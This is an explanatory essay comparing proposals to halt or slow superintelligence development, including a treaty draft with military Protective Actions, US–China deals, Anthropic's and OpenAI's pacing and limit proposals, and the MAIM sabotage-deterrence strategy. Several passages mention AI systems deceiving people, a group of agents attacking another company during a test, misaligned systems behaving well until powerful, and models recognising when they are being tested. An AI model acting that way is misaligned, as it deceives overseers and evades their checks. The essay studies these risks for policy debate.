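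If one member suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, order the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Article XII describes them as a last resort, to be used after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there was no time for those. A member could act on its own, without the Council's permission, if it had "credible evidence" that a country was building superintelligence or was about to start, whether or not that country had joined the agreement. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking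 and why, and stop once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

The legal basis for using force would be the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Scher and colleagues extend to striking first. Many treaties do not mention the use of force, but they include it because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They also hope that written rules will make it harder for a state to misuse the threat, for example as a pretext for seizing territory.

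So the treaty relies on a threat of force, which makes it more like Hendrycks and colleagues' Mutual Assured AI Malfunction than its name suggests. The agreement adds clear limits, inspections that let a country prove it is complying, and a promise not to retaliate, though countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise. The threat is also weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. If China or the United States broke the agreement, it could block any Council decision against it, and the other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power.

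A member could legally leave the agreement but would face severe consequences. Article XV uses the standard exit clause of arms-control treaties, which allows withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The draft requires a year's notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterward, it could still be a target of Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these demands go beyond anything they found in earlier treaties.

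A government leaving to build superintelligence seems unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in one another's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or members could move important equipment to third countries, which could confiscate it. These measures would be more reliable than a promise, but each government would give a rival the power to shut down a large part of its economy.

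### How the halt would begin and end

Because no government is ready to sign all this, Appendix C describes a path in six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and both countries would begin to track chips. In the second, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth they would bring the full agreement into force. The fifth stage is for solving alignment and the other problems that superintelligence would cause, and the sixth is for building it safely.

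The talks the two countries agreed to hold in September 2026 would belong in the first or second stage. Scher and colleagues give no dates and present the path as one possibility rather than a recommendation. Arms-control agreements have often grown in steps like these, and each step would give the two governments practice in dealing with each other. However, companies could keep building more capable models until binding limits took effect, so the length of the first three stages should worry anyone who thinks the danger is close.

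Ending the halt could be just as difficult. The agreement has no expiry date and sets no conditions for resuming development. Scher and colleagues propose tests, such as several years of success in alignment research, but only in their discussion of the draft. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Council could change the text, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after everyone else was ready to end it. This would protect the agreement from companies impatient to resume, but it would also let a country that was behind in AI prolong the halt for its own advantage.

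The halt might also break down. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that no longer trusted the inspections could return to the race even if it still thought superintelligence was dangerous.

### Two other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit two years earlier. Later literature also credits Akash Wasil with the treaty. It was stricter in that states would have banned the possession and use of AI systems above the limit as well as their development, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, released in March 2023. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have been legal if their developers followed safety rules such as outside audits.

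In other respects the 2023 treaty was only a sketch. States would have reported their own large concentrations of chips and promised to negotiate the creation of an agency to check the reports. The treaty would not have restricted research. Miotti wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year and lower the limits as training methods improved. The treaty could have come into force with only two members, and any member could have left with six months' notice and kept its chips. Scher and colleagues' draft deals with most of these gaps, which is largely why it is so much more intrusive.

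The two plans also differ on who could end the halt. Miotti would have let the new agency lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so the agency would have been judging its own research. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, two rival governments would have to agree to end the halt, which makes a premature end less likely but a justified one harder to reach.

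*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the limits in several such plans, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some plans would let a joint international laboratory train models above the limit that applies to everyone else. The campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵, as did the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but developers that exceed it can continue, with extra duties.

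Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that works more like the European law. Developers that use more than a certain amount of computation would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work, calls this the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

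This treaty would require much less of governments at the start. A company could train a model far larger than GPT-4 as long as the auditors were satisfied, so the world would lose little if advanced AI turned out to be safe. But the treaty would work only if the auditors could recognise danger in time. Scholefield and colleagues call the testing of AI models an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result, and nobody can think of every way a system might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Danger would be even harder to recognise if MIRI is right that a misaligned system would behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

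A conditional treaty would also have to settle whether the institutes must prove that a system is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommends tests that would give policymakers a convincing reason to stop, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to show that their systems are safe. If the institutes had to prove danger, companies could keep going until the evidence was overwhelming, which might be too late. Requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban on everything above the treaty's threshold if no existing test could prove it.

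## The case for a US–China deal or a slower pace

A deal between the United States and China would require only those two governments to find and declare their chips, whereas a worldwide halt would require nearly every government to do so. Many people inside the AI companies want an even milder plan, in which development continues but no faster than safeguards allow. Governments could probably adopt either plan sooner than a global treaty, but it is harder to tell whether either would gain enough time to make AI safe.

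### Two countries instead of 190

One argument for a bilateral deal is that the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and nearly all its leading developers. If both governments held their companies back, frontier AI would stop advancing for a while, whatever other countries did.

Two governments can also bargain faster than 190. Countries with no frontier developers would want something in return for signing a global treaty, and any of them could hold up the talks. Washington and Beijing would only have to satisfy each other. Speed would matter a great deal if AI took over AI research and left governments only months to negotiate. Even Scher and colleagues' draft starts with a council of two. Other countries could join later, and Washington could give them a reason to by allowing American companies, which design most AI chips, to sell only to countries that accepted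 the limits.

Some preparation for a deal makes sense before anyone agrees to one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends faster work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements, and diplomacy that keeps cooperation on automated AI research possible. It also recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. A larger lead could give China more reason to want limits, but it could also give the United States less reason to offer them.

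### Until the next country catches up

Scher and colleagues object that a deal between two countries would last only until a third caught up, which they estimate would take perhaps a couple of years. A lack of hardware would not prevent this. Countries outside the deal have roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Less than 1 percent of that could train GPT-4 in a month, and about a seventh could train a model the size of Grok 4 in the same time. A newcomer could also start from the open-weight models that Chinese developers have already published, and could hire engineers the deal had put out of work.

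Those 3 million chips have many owners, though, including American companies with data centres abroad. A country that did catch up would only have reached the level at which the United States and China had stopped. It would still have to develop superintelligence while both of them tried to prevent it, first by refusing to sell it chips. By then the deal would look much like Scher and colleagues' agreement, with two governments writing the rules for everyone else. So "a couple of years" is a rough guess at when a bilateral deal would need to expand, not necessarily when a catastrophe would happen.

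Whether a couple of years is long enough depends on how hard alignment is. MIRI thinks solving it could take several generations of researchers, in which case a short delay would achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A bilateral deal might therefore last about as long as Amodei wants, even though MIRI considers it far too short.

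### The call for a slower pace

Amodei took his title from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated research might push AI beyond anyone's understanding or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

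The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares their request to asking for brakes, and says they disagree among themselves. The request's vagueness probably helped attract so many signatories. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but only on the view that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

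The employees wanted a collective tool because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race. But a laboratory that races takes the lead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't, so each does better by racing whatever its rivals do. A rule that binds all of them can solve this problem, provided each can see that the others are obeying it.

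Some politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for such a rule. In a 4 September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing because they thought nothing else was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei's essay followed later that month. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. He thinks a slowdown would not have been useful in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn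 from them how alignment fails.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

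### Why slowing down leads back to China

Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under that condition, the most time the United States could gain by slowing down alone is the length of its lead. If that lead is eight months, and American developers slow to half speed while Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts sixteen months. In that time, American developers make eight months' worth of progress instead of sixteen, a gain of eight months. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts thirty-two months, but the gain is still eight.

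The American lead is about seven to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. One way to make up the difference is to widen the lead. Amodei supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic makes the same case in a paper on two possible versions of 2028. In one, tighter controls and faster adoption of AI give democracies a commanding lead. In the other, governments fail to act and China is competitive near the frontier. The Americans could gain more than the calculation suggests if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, because both sides would then slow down.

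The other way is for China to slow down too, which a bilateral deal would achieve. The limit would then be the two countries' lead over everyone else, which Scher and colleagues estimate at a couple of years. Pacing and a US–China deal are therefore closer to one plan than they first appear.

Pursuing both ways at once may be difficult. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That response is predictable from a state newspaper, but it is also a natural reading of a plan that offers China cooperation while cutting off its access to chips. Supporters of export controls can reply that China has little reason to bargain with a rival it expects to overtake.

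### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Mynavi News gives the details in a Japanese report on the essay, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. The earlier assessments matter because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer sees it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could stop a company from training or using one that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block a model that lacked the safeguards required for its level of capability.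 States could pass stricter laws, and companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

The most novel proposal is a waiting period. After training a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

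The rule would limit how often AI could improve its successor, but not how large each improvement could be. A company might also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too small to produce what counts as a much more capable model. Regulators would need a good measure of capability to prevent this, and OpenAI had proposed one eight days earlier.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

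In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it, giving every possible next token a probability.

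To score a model, testers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. If a text had two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

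Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores along with the abilities that appeared at each level. The perplexities below are calculated on the assumption that the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
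| A recent, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences in score look tiny next to the changes in ability. Pachocki emphasises that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks that as soon as 2027 AI could do for pretraining research what it has just done for mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

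Perplexity has an advantage over the FLOP limits in Scher and colleagues' draft because it would fall as pretraining methods improved, whereas a FLOP limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. But measuring perplexity requires access to the model itself, while inspectors can estimate computation by counting chips.

Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which outsiders do not have. Mint's *Explained* adds that scores are comparable only when the models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one uses tokens twice as long. It makes half as many predictions, each covering twice as much text, so its log-perplexity is double the other's, for example 1.6 instead of 0.8. These correspond to perplexities of about 5 and 2.2.

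A neutral body could solve part of this by testing every laboratory's models on the same secret texts and calculating the score per character. It would still have to allow for differences in training data, since a model trained mostly on code would predict code well without being more intelligent in general. Pachocki notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they were trained on little of it.

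A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only what a model gains from pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model by other means, which is why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. Perplexity also has a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows how low it is. As models approach that floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. A limit set near it would have to be especially precise, because a small error could allow a dangerous gain.

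Other companies have doubts too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Perplexity seems useful as one measure of progress but would be a weak limit by itself.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

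A few hours after Amodei published his proposals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on Pachocki's idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Developers could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the model.

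Altman and Brockman would keep a limit on AI even if researchers solved alignment, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. This position goes further than many arguments for a halt, which treat solving alignment as the main condition for ending it. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and asks every frontier lab to commit to the same.

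The proposal leaves out most of the details needed to enforce it. Altman and Brockman give no figure for the first limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that they do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

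According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two companies' proposals is that OpenAI would leave decisions to an agreement among the laboratories, while Amodei would leave them to the law. Without penalties, an agreement would leave each company just as tempted to race. But legislation takes time, and in September Amodei himself urged companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Evaluators inside the companies could at least tell each laboratory whether the others were keeping their commitments.

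### Voluntary delays and commercial motives

Both companies have also slowed down on their own. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

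UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, which starts after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but safety research can go ahead.

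These delays are small. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year. They are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It also says that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock market listing documents. That disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements in such documents carry legal risk, and less likely to have been invented for the essay.

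Amodei published his proposals eleven days after that listing, which UA.News calls the largest in history. Shared rules would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, because both are near the front and a slowdown that binds everyone makes it harder for rivals to overtake them. Audits and security requirements also take up a larger share of a smaller competitor's income. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

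This interest is a reason to examine the details of any law, but weak evidence against the idea. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would also want rules that bind its rivals, because otherwise it would lose the lead by being cautious. The most important detail is who judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough. At present, Anthropic decides for itself when its next training run can begin.

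### Slowing down or stopping

Supporters of a ban think all this does not go far enough. After Amodei's second essay, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" and promoted a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

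The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves those states out. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If so, Amodei and the supporters of a halt disagree mainly about whether China would join and comply. Otherwise, they disagree about safety, and Mowshowitz thinks Amodei gives little argument for his confidence that careful companies can make the risk very small.

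Researchers could go on studying existing systems for years during a halt, so Amodei's case for learning from today's models does not settle the matter either. The best reply is that new models bring new problems. Pachocki expects the next generation to be better at recognising when someone is testing it, and researchers cannot fully study that behaviour until such models exist. This is a good argument for continuing slowly if each step is small enough that a mistake would be survivable, but MIRI doubts that anyone can know in advance whether a step is that small.

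The two sides also differ on how restraint should end. A halt continues until governments agree to lift it, which could delay the benefits of AI for decades. Under a slowdown, development pauses at each threshold and resumes once a company has shown that its safeguards are adequate. People get the benefits sooner, and evidence from each model can inform the next decision, but whoever judges the safeguards faces pressure to approve them every time because billions of dollars depend on the decision.

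Mowshowitz doubts the judges will be strong enough. He welcomes embedded evaluators but says the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could write a reassuring risk report if it wanted to, and that tests achieve little unless failing them has consequences. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain how the company would know this, or why it would then stop.

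## The case for deterrence by mutual sabotage

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect it to work even if companies abandon a voluntary slowdown and governments refuse to sign a treaty, because it relies on each state's wish to protect itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the idea in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The three argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence, and that any government that understands this has a reason not to try to build one.

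### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose one country is close to superintelligence and its engineers can control the system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all military research, so this country would keep getting new weapons before anyone else. It might get a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's infrastructure all at once, or even cancel out nuclear deterrence, for example by locating every missile submarine or shooting down any missile fired in reply. The country would then have a "strategic monopoly", and its rivals would survive only if it let them. Promises would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intentions.

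If the engineers cannot control the system, rivals are in as much danger as the country that built it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their name for the feedback loop that would start if AI took over AI research completely. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. The copies would be equivalent to a million human researchers, and even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who started a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

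Leaders might take that gamble if they feared falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more, over 30,000 times higher.

A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it thinks anyone can align a superintelligence. This strengthens the argument, since MIRI and the AI companies disagree about whether anyone can. But the argument won't persuade a government that thinks superintelligence is far off or would be less powerful than Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

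They also cite two cases from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that fear of a rival's weapon can make people consider drastic measures. But the United States attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons.

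### Why the threat is believable

A frontier AI project needs data centres too large to hide, and no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A government could bury its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long and would bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival might win the race in the meantime. Burial also would not stop hackers or disloyal employees, and the rival could still threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

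Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning against a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers. They believe China, which could easily spot the compound by satellite, would attack it rather than wait to find out whether the Americans would dominate the world or lose control of the superintelligence.

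*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that a state making an open bid for dominance must expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage deters mainly by making a bid not worth the effort. If rivals would stop nine bids out of ten, success would have to be worth more than ten times the cost of trying to justify a bid. Some leaders might value control of the world that highly, so the threat is stronger if they also fear that the conflict would spread beyond their data centres.

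### From spying to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, which disrupts a project without revealing that anyone interfered, as the Stuxnet computer worm was designed to do to Iran's nuclear programme. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical strikes, which they think would probably be unnecessary. The highest rung is broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats to targets unrelated to AI.

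Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor warning. Training runs can fail for many reasons, so the victim might think the failure was an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence does not require anyone to identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage is enough. That is true if a government already expects sabotage, but otherwise it needs a clearer signal.

This is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja want states to increase the pressure in stages. Even a rival determined to build superintelligence would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its data centres and refused all inspections, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify these steps, though the escalation ladder suggests they could include force.

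### A description and a recommendation

MAIM is both a description and a recommendation. The description is that the great powers already live under the threat of sabotage, and the recommendation is that they make this situation more stable. A government could accept the description but reject the recommendation, for instance by hiding its project. It could also doubt that anyone would attack today but still want to build a deterrent.

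The claim that MAIM already exists is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it in one passage as the current situation and in another as something the powers are approaching. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, but deterrence also requires leaders to believe that their rivals would act, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security officials come to understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

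*Superintelligence Strategy* also observes that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, the activity that the threat of sabotage is meant to deter. If governments feared sabotage, they would probably not let companies announce these plans openly. The great powers have the means to sabotage each other, but there is little sign that fear of sabotage is restraining anyone.

The recommendation could still be right. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race gives states a motive to attack even if no one adopts MAIM as a policy. A state with poor intelligence about its rivals, or one surprised by a sudden breakthrough, might attack too early or by mistake. They say that many complaints about MAIM are complaints about the race itself, and that their proposals would make an attack less likely to come as a surprise.

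### Keeping the standoff stable

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems engineer the next generation by themselves. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems doing this. They reject "AGI" as a red line because it is too vague to shape anyone's behaviour.

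Hendrycks and Khoja do not think every red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Rivals have other reasons to leave the American power grid alone, so their restraint is weak evidence that vague threats work. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep talking so that each learns how the others would respond to particular developments.

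Even a recursion may be hard to recognise. Companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so an outside government would have to judge when human researchers had stopped mattering. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. If it proved faster, states could agree on earlier red lines, provided they had inspections to enforce them.

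Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. They also want states to get better at such cyberattacks, which would make missiles less necessary. They want new data centres built far from cities, as missile silos were in the Cold War, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

More surprisingly, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states leave their own projects vulnerable to sabotage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. The paper proposes similar understandings against fortifying large data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could make rivals expect a bid for dominance.

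Deterrence by sabotage is hard to combine with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals. Security would have to stop a criminal gang but not a great power's intelligence agency. That may be possible while the agencies are far more skilled than criminals, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to give small groups hacking abilities that only governments have had.

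States also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, or they might attack data centres that only run chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to check for hidden military deployments. Human inspectors might leak a data centre's secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They call this idea speculative. It would also require both governments to trust the inspecting AI.

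Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to watch and stop projects both alone and together:

| | A state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a project | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | A joint off-switch |

The joint off-switch resembles the switches that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. It would be much safer than a missile strike, but governments would have to install it before a crisis.

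### Terrorists and national strength

Deterrence works only on people who care about the consequences, so Hendrycks and colleagues add a nonproliferation policy to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that named the buyer, and officials would visit the buyer to check that the chips were still there. Software built into a chip could estimate the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut the chip down if a smuggler took it abroad. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and prevent people from using their models to make weapons. Chip tracking would also help deterrence, because states would have fewer places to search for a secret project.

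The last part of the strategy is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to use AI in their armed forces and economies, pass laws governing AI agents, and prepare for the unrest that rapid automation could cause. They also want the United States to make more advanced chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's. MAIM therefore allows far more development than a halt would. A company could keep building better models as long as no rival country saw them as a bid for dominance.

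This freedom makes the strategy easier for governments to accept but less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile chip supply chain among the ways to disrupt a rival, but a country that made its own chips would be harder to disrupt this way. Ordinary commercial progress could also bring several countries close to a recursion, leaving each less time to react if another started one.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

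Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In both cases, states hold back because they are vulnerable, but MAIM threatens an AI project rather than whole populations, and a successful cyberattack on a data centre might kill nobody. A leader might therefore be more willing to carry out the threat, which makes it more believable. But it is also less frightening, because a country that loses a data centre can build another.

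MAIM also differs from MAD in its timing. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before its rival has the weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They use the difference to answer critics who object that MAIM lacks the conditions that make MAD work, such as reliable retaliation. MAIM does not need retaliation, but it does need good intelligence, because a state has to judge what a rival's unfinished project will become, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

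MAIM would exist alongside MAD, since the countries most likely to sabotage each other would still have nuclear weapons. Those weapons could discourage them from going beyond a cyberattack, but would make any escalation more dangerous. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will delay a dangerous superintelligence for some years, until states can build something more reliable.

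### When many states hold the threat

MAIM can include states other than the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the Multipolar Strategy, and they expect a project to fail if *any* capable rival finds it too risky. Each state able to sabotage a project therefore has something like a veto over superintelligence, without signing a treaty or winning a seat on a council. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even an ally might object to an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten the ally too.

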